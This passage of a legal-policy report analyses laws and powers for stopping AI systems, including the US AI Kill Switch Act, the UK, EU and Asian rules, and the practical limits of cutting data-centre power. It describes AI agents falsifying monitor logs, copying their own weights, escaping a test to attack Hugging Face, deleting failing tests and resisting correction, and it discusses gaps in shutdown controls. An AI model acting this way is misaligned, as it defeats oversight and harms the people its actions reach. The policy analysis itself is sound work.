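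Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) report that Judge Lin vacated the designation under section 3252, and the National Law Review adds that she issued a permanent injunction. But the designation under section 4713 remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and contract work. Mondaq advises contractors that they need not remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, and that their unrelated commercial use is not necessarily affected.

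Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. Such petitions usually fail, but the dissent and the conflicting California ruling improve Anthropic's chances.

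### How far judges should defer

In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial management of military AI during a war. This comparison is the best argument for deference, because judges have little access to intelligence and a court's mistake in wartime could lead to deaths.

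Judge Lin also accepted that the government deserved deference on national security, but she quoted the Supreme Court's warning that such concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". Deference makes most sense for predictions, such as whether an enemy would exploit a flaw. It makes less sense when a court interprets a statute, which the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to do independently, or assesses a technical claim that the government has abandoned.

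The D.C. Circuit does not uphold every emergency order. On 4 December it refused to reconsider a decision striking down an order to keep a Michigan coal plant open (Goldberg, 2026, *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*). The timing of the government's evidence can also matter. Michael's memorandum was dated one business day after Hegseth announced his decision, which helped persuade Judge Lin that the stated reasons were a pretext. A government defending an AI shutdown would therefore be wise to compile its evidence before acting.

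### Suspending rights in an emergency

The US Constitution has no general clause for suspending rights in a crisis, although it allows habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, to be suspended during rebellion or invasion. Many other countries can derogate from human-rights treaties, temporarily setting aside some of their obligations.

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, allows a state to suspend some of its obligations under the treaty in an officially proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". Measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires, must respect the state's other international obligations, and must not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. The state must also tell the other parties to the treaty which obligations it has suspended and why. It may never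 suspend certain rights, including the right to life, the ban on torture, and freedom of thought and religion.

Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights has a similar test, allowing derogation in war or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Its list of rights that states cannot suspend is shorter and includes the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive punishment, and the right to life except for deaths from lawful acts of war. Neither treaty protects free expression from derogation.

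The Siracusa Principles, which legal experts drew up in 1984, are not binding, but they explain how to apply Article 4 in more detail than the treaty does. Under them, an emergency must affect the whole population and threaten people's physical safety, the state's independence or territory, or the basic functioning of institutions that protect rights. Each measure must address an actual, clear, present or imminent danger, and an "apprehension of potential danger" is not enough. An AI system that was disabling a country's power and water supplies could meet this standard, but a model that might become dangerous after another year of training would not.

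European judges have been somewhat more flexible about when a state may act. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United Kingdom derogated from the convention so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In *A and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state need not wait for disaster before acting. But it ruled against the detentions because the law unjustifiably singled out foreigners when British citizens could pose the same threat. A measure against a dangerous model could face the same objection if it treated users differently by nationality.

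Most AI interventions would not need a derogation, because both treaties already allow restrictions on expression that have a legal basis, pursue a legitimate aim such as national security, and are necessary and proportionate. The European system also lets states control the use of property in the public interest. During the COVID-19 pandemic, only about ten European states formally derogated from the convention, while others closed businesses under their ordinary powers.

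The treaties also differ in whom they protect. A company can bring a claim under the European Convention, whose first protocol protects property. The UN covenant protects individuals and contains no general right to property, so a developer would have little use for it. The developer's users, however, could complain about lost access to information. The United States is a party only to the covenant, which it ratified in 1992 with a declaration that its main provisions do not by themselves create rights enforceable in American courts.

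## Laws written to let governments stop AI systems

Much of the argument in Anthropic's disputes with the government was about whether older statutes fitted an AI developer. A law written for AI could settle in advance who may order a system stopped, on what evidence, and who reviews the order. Few such laws exist. Perez, who teaches law at Bar-Ilan University, surveyed forty AI governance instruments, ranging from statutes to companies' own safety policies, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven.

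The figure of seven in forty understates how much law there is, because thirteen of the forty are American state statutes on companion chatbots that all address the same problem. About eleven others, such as the OECD's AI principles and OpenAI's safety framework, are voluntary, so they could not contain a binding requirement. Nearly half of the rest do contain one. But only three of those seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system while it is running, and this is more telling than the overall count. The other four mostly let officials suspend a service.

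Perez thinks lawmakers have focused too much on the red button and too little on the people around it. A law on stopping has to settle what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. His simplest example is an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom in February 2026 and the steps caught his shirt. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, although any rider could have pressed the marked button beside it. The man died ten days later. Stopping is harder in a chemical plant, where operators must shut equipment down in the right order, and on a railway, where halting one train affects others. An AI agent may also work around the stop.

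### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an AI system slowed, suspended or shut down. The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects federal networks and helps protect power grids, hospitals and other critical services. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026.

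The bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at the market price of American cloud computing. It covers a company that runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. These conditions leave out a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything, and probably also a developer that only publishes its model for download. The secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after. These updates would help the law keep up with the technology, but they would also let the secretary, who holds the power, decide whom it applies to.

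Covered companies would have to maintain the technical means to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report any covered incident within 15 days of learning of it.

The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

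- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario.

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Its examples include a system disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Unlike RAND's definition, the bill's does not require potential for catastrophe. Read literally, it covers a coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished. The secretary could not lawfully order a nationwide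 shutdown in response, because an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. But the secretary could easily make the finding required to use the power against almost any large developer.

Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating data, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. Officials must check that confirmation, for example by inspecting the site. The secretary must also report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline.

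According to Perez, the House referred the bill, H.R. 9917, to its Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection, and Moran is the bill's only cosponsor. Lieu said on CNBC in August that Congress needed to pass it before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

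### Testing the bill on a hypothetical incident

Suppose a large developer sells an AI agent that keeps businesses' accounts. On 1 March the developer's engineers discover the agent has been editing the logs its monitor reads. This is concealment, so the secretary could already act, but the company has until 16 March to tell the government. On 4 March the agent copies its own weights and starts running on servers it has rented from a cloud company. The cloud company notices on 10 March and calls federal officials, and the secretary orders a shutdown that evening.

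The bill would serve officials well up to this point. They would not have to find a foreign threat, as they would under the emergency economic powers, or wait for anyone to suffer harm. The developer would already have the means to comply, and investigators would still have the weights and the logs.

The developer would have 48 hours, until the evening of 12 March, to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to keep the system off meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The developer could also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order within 60 days, by 9 May. If the developer disobeyed the order, the secretary could, after notice and a hearing, fine it up to $20 million a day. For the smallest company the bill covers, 25 days of fines could equal a year's revenue from the technology.

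But the order would not stop the copies on the rented servers, because the secretary can give orders only to the covered company involved in the incident, and the cloud company merely rented out machines. Perez notes that none of the bill's measures covers the servers, the computing hardware or the power supply.

Suppose the developer finds the fault and repairs it by April. The bill neither ends the order at that point nor specifies what the developer must prove before restarting. The deadline for asking the secretary to reconsider passed in March. The developer could still go to court, but judges normally consider whether an order was lawful when officials made it, not whether it is still needed. The secretary could lift the order voluntarily, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX, but the FAA had committed in writing to doing so once the emergency was over.

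The bill also would not have let the secretary order anything before 1 March, because no incident had happened yet. This would have been true even if a safety test in February had shown that the agent would copy itself at the first opportunity. The bill mentions "a credible risk of a covered incident" only in describing a graduated response that the secretary must consider when writing rules about companies' shutdown tools, and such a risk does not give the secretary the power to issue orders.

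All four kinds of incident also exclude anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion makes sense because developers need to provoke bad behaviour to find it, and they would test less if every alarming result exposed them to a shutdown. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exemption ended once the agents got out. OpenAI could answer that the run was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Congress could settle the question by exempting only behaviour that stays inside the controlled environment.

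The reporting deadline would also have been too long. If it had run from 5 July, when OpenAI discovered the agents' takeover, the company could have waited until 20 July to report it, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors' announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as addressing both the Hugging Face attack and the problem behind the June order against Anthropic. The second claim is also doubtful. Officials feared that someone might misuse a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and no one had shown that the model had caused deaths, concealed anything or resisted a shutdown. To act under the bill, the government would have needed a strained reading of "loss of control". The bill therefore covers misbehavior by a model itself broadly, but misuse by people only narrowly.

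A less obvious weakness is that a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a late report or a faulty form, but much less so for a shutdown mechanism that fails in an emergency, when the government might have only minutes to act.

### California and New York

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability two years earlier. Its S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of a model's training, the model itself and every modified version under their control. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

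The law that California did pass, S.B. 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty. As Perez points out, neither law lets anyone stop the model after the report arrives.

California's only binding rule in his survey for stopping the use of an AI system concerns the labelling of AI-generated content. Under the state's AI Transparency Act, a developer that knows a customer has disabled the hidden marks identifying such content must revoke the customer's licence within 96 hours. The customer must then stop using the system, but everyone else can continue. The legislature also considered the PAUSE Act, which did not become law. It would have required a companion chatbot to stop responding if a user gave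 a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the case.

### The British proposals

In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a different kind of switch, as an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The campaign group ControlAI, which also supports the American bill, says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with him on the proposal. Eleven other MPs backed the amendment, including Conservatives and a member of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru.

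UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) would let ministers make regulations allowing the Secretary of State to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that the data centre makes available to many people in the UK or to essential services. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had caused or contributed to a breach or failure of an important computer network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

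In the bookkeeping case, the Secretary of State could not have acted on 1 March, because falsified logs alone do not threaten catastrophe. But if the agent had later broken into the power grid from servers in Britain, the Secretary of State could have closed the data centre that housed them. The British power is therefore harder to trigger than the American one, but it extends to machines that the developer does not control. It would also cover misuse, because the amendment applies whether or not the AI acts autonomously. However, closing a data centre may also cut off hundreds of unrelated customers.

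Sobel's text covers what happens before and after an order more thoroughly. Data centres would have to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. Within seven days of a direction, the Secretary of State would have to give Parliament the reasons and try to arrange a debate in each House. A data centre could reopen only after reporting on the incident and taking steps to prevent another one. If officials entered the premises or turned systems off themselves to enforce the rules, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measure or award compensation. The text does not clearly extend the right to compensation to the original shutdown direction, although the operator could still seek ordinary judicial review. Like the American bill, the amendment sets no end date.

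The House of Commons considered the amendment with a group of others on 16 June, as Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. The campaign continued in the House of Lords, where the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed his own amendment, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

The government has moved more cautiously. In September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). In October the government said that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were working out how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents, and that it wanted a way to learn from near misses (HSF Kramer, 2026, *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And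 The US)*). On 19 October it then tabled its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats. Detailed regulations and a consultation with industry are to follow.

The government's clause has drawn criticism for giving ministers too much discretion. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalise those that refuse. She objected that the government had introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament about a day to examine it. She also worried that more regulation would delay Britain's access to the foreign models it depends on, and cited research finding that developers had delayed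 or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. That figure predates the clause and concerns releases, so it is weak evidence about the effects of an emergency power that ministers might never use. Her objection to the limited scrutiny is stronger, because later regulations will determine much of what the clause means in practice.

### The European Union and Asia

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a stop button. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state, which the Act does not define. Perez stresses that the Act leaves control of the button to the company using the system and gives no public authority the power to press it.

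European officials have to use market regulation instead. If a high-risk system breaks the rules and endangers people, national authorities can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. A recall can include disabling a system already in use, but the procedure suits a defective product better than an agent that is spreading. Article 93 lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

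The Commission has been able to use its power over general-purpose models since August 2026. The rules on high-risk systems, including the requirement for a stop button, were due to apply the same month, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by more than a year.

South Korea has the most direct emergency power on paper. Under its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. The recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could order the shutdown of a system that lacks one. Perez also doubts that a power shared by so many agencies, without a body to coordinate them, could work in a real emergency. Korea's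 newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to stop breaching its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

China's rules mainly control information. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it and to correct the model. Regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the circumstances are serious. Under measures on humanlike chatbots that took effect on 15 July 2026, a provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the chatbot's functions or stop the service, and must keep the records. These measures could be useful against a dangerous consumer product, but they do not cover an agent that works inside a factory or laboratory and never offers a service to the public.

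Perez considers Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, the national law that divides responsibility most completely. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension or recall. If a system was already running when the law took effect, officials can intervene as soon as they find a risk of serious harm.

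| Law | Who can order a stop | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Secretary of Homeland Security | After one of four incidents outside testing | Bill referred to a House subcommittee |
| Sobel's amendment (UK) | Secretary of State | After an AI-related network compromise that poses a catastrophic risk | Proposed; the government has tabled a different clause |
| AI Act (EU) | National authorities; the Commission for general-purpose models | When a system is dangerous or breaks the rules | Commission's powers apply; delay proposed for high-risk rules |
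| Informatization act (Korea) | Head of any central agency | To prevent imminent harm to life or body | In force |
| AI framework act (Korea) | Science minister | After an investigation finds a breach | In force |
| Generative AI and chatbot measures (China) | Cyberspace and other regulators | Mainly when a provider refuses to correct a fault | In force |
| Law on AI (Vietnam) | State agencies | After a serious incident; for older systems, on a risk of serious harm | In force |

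### What was missing in past incidents

A law like the AI Kill Switch Act requires companies to keep the means to stop their systems and gives officials the authority to have those means used. Perez studied past incidents to find out whether the means or the authority is usually missing.

Perez took his cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a non-profit organisation, as it stood in May 2026, when it held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each code the other 1,400 independently. They coded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements with rules he had fixed before applying them to the full set, and decided the hard cases himself. He excluded 187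 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these cases, or about 80%. In the other 241, an institution usually stopped it. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government bodies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms and cloud providers cut off another 34. A technical cutoff inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, worked in only 32 cases.

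Perez then looked at why the 972 systems had kept running. In 340 cases, someone could have stopped the system but did not. The other 632 could have been stopped in principle, but Perez judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of them and technology in 126. This is his main evidence that stopping AI is more of a legal problem than a technical one.

For AI agents, the result is the reverse. Only 35 of the 632 cases involved systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, and technology was missing in 30 of them. Most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents. For the systems that most worry the bill's sponsors, the study therefore supports the requirement to maintain shutdown tools more than the power to give orders, but six software agents are far too few to settle the matter. Resistance to being stopped appeared in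 two of the 1,213 incidents. A Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

Two features of the method push the 80% figure upwards. The database contains only reported incidents, so it may miss cases where an engineer quietly stopped a system before it did damage. Perez also counted systems withdrawn after the harm was complete as not stopped, so some of the 972 companies did eventually act. The snapshot predates the Hugging Face attack.

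The classification of causes is less reliable than the count of stops. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models agreed, he changed five. He also treated deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, although he noted that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. A reader who considers this a technical problem would remove many cases from the 506. Perez acknowledges these limits, and they do not undermine his finding that most of the harmful systems that have been stopped were stopped by institutions rather than switches.

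### Objections and the sponsors' replies

In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) rejects the objection that the government already has enough power. He argues that the June order proves the opposite, because Washington had to improvise with a trade law that offered nothing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. The order's doubtful legal basis supports him. He also says the bill allows a shutdown "only when nothing less will do", but the bill contains no such test of necessity. It requires only that an order be proportionate to the incident, so the secretary could shut a system down at once even if slowing it would have been enough. When making rules, the secretary must consider the graduated response that Lieu emphasises, but need not follow a series of steps before ordering a shutdown.

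A broader objection is that governments should not regulate technology to prevent harms that may never happen. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to experiment with new technologies unless there is a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. By this standard the bill is milder than a licensing system, because no company would need permission to release a model. But the definition of loss of control would still let the secretary act against a company whose system had harmed nobody. Requiring a risk of serious harm, as Sobel's amendment does, would meet much of this objection.

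The bill's supporters also deny that it would slow innovation. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argues in the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office that developers able to shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers. If those benefits were the only consideration, companies would build shutdown tools without a law. Yet Perez found that none of the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft commits the developer to building a way to stop a running model. The companies may have such tools anyway, but nothing obliges them to keep the tools working.

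Objections to S.B. 1047 also apply to the AI Kill Switch Act. In his veto message, Newsom warned that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The secretary's annual review of the definitions partly addresses this concern. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li feared that a mandatory kill switch would discourage people from building on freely available models, because somebody might later switch those models off. The Act mostly avoids this problem by concentrating on hosted services, but this leaves downloadable models largely outside the law.

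Lieu cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported making companies maintain a shutdown capability. The question was about what companies must be able to do, so the result does not show that voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when to use that capability. He also compares the bill to existing powers over dangerous products, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordering contaminated food off the shelves. Congress could use the FDA's power as a model for improving the bill. The FDA can act before anyone falls ill if there is a reasonable probability that food will cause serious illness or death, but it must first give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily. If it issues an order, it must offer a hearing within two days and lift the order if that review finds inadequate grounds for keeping it.

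## Choosing and carrying out a proportionate measure

Officials who have a legal power to act must still decide how to use it. They can monitor a system while it runs, cut the electricity to the building that houses it, or do something in between. Harsher measures usually harm more bystanders and are not always more effective.

### From watching a system to cutting its power

Monitoring is the mildest measure. The developer or deployer has to carry it out, and American officials can compel some of it by demanding information under the Defense Production Act or obtaining a search warrant. OpenAI overhauled its response system after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor now watches its agents' reasoning, and the company aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Monitoring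 takes away some of users' privacy, because someone may read what they ask the system to do.

Revoking access means cancelling the passwords, accounts and payment methods that an agent uses. Deployers, cloud companies and banks can often do this under their contracts. If they refuse, a judge can order them to do it, and the state can use sanctions law against foreign customers. Revoking access mainly harms people whose legitimate work the agent was doing.

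A developer can also disable one capability by blocking a type of request, and a deployer can do it by removing a tool. Perez gives the example of the US road safety regulator, which recalled about two million Teslas in December 2023 over their Autosteer feature. The remedy was a software update that added alerts and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road. The European Commission can require similar repairs to a general-purpose AI model that poses a serious risk. American officials have no equivalent power, so they must negotiate, as they did over the new classifier for Fable 5. Disabling a capability harms people who need it for good purposes, such as the defenders at Hugging Face whose requests commercial models refused.

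Only the developer can suspend a model that it hosts. The Commission can order the developer to do so, but the US government has had to rely on export controls of doubtful reach. Suspension affects every customer, although some can move to a competitor. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, law professor Thinh Nguyen points out that the program around a model can connect to a different one if the first becomes unavailable. A partial suspension does less harm. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the company's most serious threshold for hacking ability. As Perez recounts, OpenAI paused internal uses that did not meet stronger security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but continued developing it.

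Closing a facility requires its operator to switch off the machines. A court can order an unwilling operator to do so, and British ministers could give the same order by emergency regulation. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judged that data-centre restrictions faced no technological hurdles, whereas controls built into the chips lacked even working prototypes. Closing a shared data centre would also cut off service to every other tenant.

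Cutting the network involves more parties, because internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator may each control a connection. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, describes the American legal authorities for compelling these parties as "ill-suited, untested, or both". Voluntary cooperation has worked before, but it is fragile. When the Conficker worm spread in 2008, antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it. Perez quotes a participant who said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A network cut harms the same tenants as a closure, and it may also lock out engineers trying to repair the system remotely.

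Colgan and colleagues put cutting the power last in their sequence of responses because it is the least precise and most disruptive measure. The utility or grid operator has to do it, and neighbours on the same line may also lose power.

### The four-step test

Courts in Germany, Canada, the United Kingdom and many other countries use a four-step test to decide whether a measure that limits somebody's rights is proportionate:

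1. **Legitimate aim.** The measure must serve a purpose important enough to justify limiting a right.
2. **Suitability.** It must be capable of advancing that purpose, at least in part.
3. **Necessity.** No less harmful measure would achieve the purpose about as well.
4. **Balance.** The good that the measure does must outweigh the harm.

A measure that fails any step is unlawful. In 2009 the British Treasury banned financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because the bank might help finance Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2013. Everyone agreed that the aim was legitimate, but the justices found the ban disproportionate by five votes to four, because other banks posed the same risk and the Treasury had not justified singling out this one. A government that suspended one developer's model but not equally capable rival models could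 face the same objection.

American courts have no general proportionality test. When a measure restricts speech because of its content, they ask whether it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, an inquiry that resembles the first three steps. They are much more lenient with ordinary economic regulation. If the AI Kill Switch Act became law, judges would have to decide how much of the four-step test to read into its requirement that orders be proportionate.

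Critics distrust the last step because it compares things that have no common measure. Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court likened such balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. The criticism has some force when a court weighs national security against free expression, but much less against steps two and three, which involve mostly factual questions and require officials to identify the alternatives.

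### A worked case

The following case adapts a scenario from Colgan and colleagues. All the figures are invented for illustration.

A mid-sized firm has licensed a frontier model and turned it into an agent for commercial cyber operations. The agent runs on rented machines in a data centre that also hosts a hospital group's records and a payments company. It has broken into several hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and is extracting money from them. The firm says nothing is wrong because its own monitoring looks normal. The model's developer has no control over the firm's copy. If nobody acts, the expected loss over the next ten days is $500 million. Officials draw up nine options.

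| Option | Share of loss averted | Loss averted | Harm to third parties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over the agent for the intelligence service | 90% | $450m | $10m | Fails step 1 |
| Monitor the agent only | 0% | $0 | $0 | Fails step 2 |
| Suspend the developer's public model | 0% | $0 | $300m | Fails step 2 |
| Cut the data centre's network | 85% | $425m | $600m | Fails step 3 |
| Cut the data centre's power | 30% | $150m | $700m | Fails step 3 |
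| Close the whole data centre | 95% | $475m | $600m | Fails step 4 |
| Remove the agent's hacking tools | 40% | $200m | $2m | Passes |
| Revoke its known passwords and accounts | 50% | $250m | $5m | Passes |
| Switch off only the firm's machines | 90% | $450m | $10m | Passes |

Taking over the agent would end the break-ins, but its real purpose would be to acquire a weapon, so it fails at the first step despite its good figures. Monitoring alone and suspending the developer's public model both fail the test of suitability because neither would stop the break-ins. Suspension would be much harsher than monitoring, but it would have no effect on the firm, which runs its own copy of the model.

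At the third step, the court compares the remaining options. Cutting the network would avert slightly less of the loss than switching off the firm's machines and would do sixty times as much harm. Cutting the power is worse still, because backup generators would keep the machines running for most of the ten days. On a strict reading, closing the whole building passes this step, because it would avert slightly more of the loss than switching off only the firm's machines. Some judges would reject it here because the difference is so small. It fails at the fourth step, because averting $475 million of loss does not justify causing $600 million of harm.

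The test establishes which measures are lawful, but not which is best. Of the three options that remain, officials should switch off the firm's machines, because this is worth $440 million after subtracting the harm to third parties, compared with $245 million for revoking access and $198 million for removing the tools.

This result depends on the data centre knowing which machines the firm rents. If it doesn't, the best option is unavailable, and the two measures left to officials each avert half the loss or less. If the expected loss were $2 billion, closing the building would avert $1.9 billion and would seem to pass the fourth step easily. But it would avert only $100 million more than the narrow shutdown while causing $590 million more harm. A court should therefore weigh a harsher measure's extra benefit against its extra harm, and not just ask whether the measure is better than doing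 nothing.

Real judges would not work from a table like this. Nobody could know the percentages so exactly, and a court would not put a price on the danger to the hospital group's patients.

### Why American officials could not cut the power in time

In a paper published on 28 October 2026, Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the United States decided tomorrow to stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully. They are considering a moderately dangerous system that runs on identifiable machines and that its developer cannot stop. If a system threatened civilisation, they expect that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

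American emergency powers over electricity exist mainly to keep the power on. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order companies to generate and deliver electricity in an emergency. *The President and the Power Grid*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review, describes how the Trump administration has used powers designed for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reports that an October 2026 order allowed the grid operator, PJM, to direct large electricity users such as data centres onto backup power. The electricity blogger kilovar1959 explains in *The October Tell* that this was a last resort for when rolling blackouts were imminent or under way, and that PJM never used it. If it had, the data centres would have kept running on their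 own generators.

PJM, which manages the grid in all or part of thirteen states and Washington, D.C., proposed in August to make data centres switch to backup power before households lost supply. It acknowledged that it had no authority to curtail power to those sites and would need others to cooperate, according to a Reuters report carried by Slashdot. In October, federal regulators rejected a plan to give data centres more responsibility during shortages, according to *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026). If grid operators lack clear authority to reduce a data centre's supply during a shortage, the kind of emergency they know best, they are unlikely to have it for an escaped AI.

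Officials would face institutional obstacles before they could ask a utility to cut the power. They would first have to find the machines, which could be at any of many small, hard-to-detect sites because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The developer might resist for commercial or legal reasons. Colgan and colleagues also warn that the people involved might not agree quickly enough that control had been lost.

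Even a successful disconnection from the grid might not stop a data centre's machines, because they may switch to backup power. In July 2026 a transmission line fault in Ashburn, Virginia, made data centres do this, and demand on the grid fell by more than 3 gigawatts almost instantly, according to pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026). A sudden drop of that size can destabilise a grid, and Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, argues that reliability rules do not yet deal adequately with this behaviour. Officials who disconnected a large site without warning could therefore endanger other customers while the AI kept running.

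If private firms will not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts. A court order to the data centre's operator has a practical advantage over one to the utility, because the operator controls the generators and machines as well as the grid connection. However, the agent could continue its break-ins while lawyers prepared the application.

The paper's conclusion is about legal compulsion rather than technical difficulty. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told USA Today that stopping AI in a single building "could be trivially easy", for instance by pulling a plug, and a willing operator could do it at once. No court has ruled on whether existing powers extend further than Colgan and colleagues think. A judge might read them more broadly in a crisis, but it would be unwise to plan on that. Colgan and colleagues also concede that cutting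 off electricity is unlikely to work against a system that can move elsewhere faster than officials can act.

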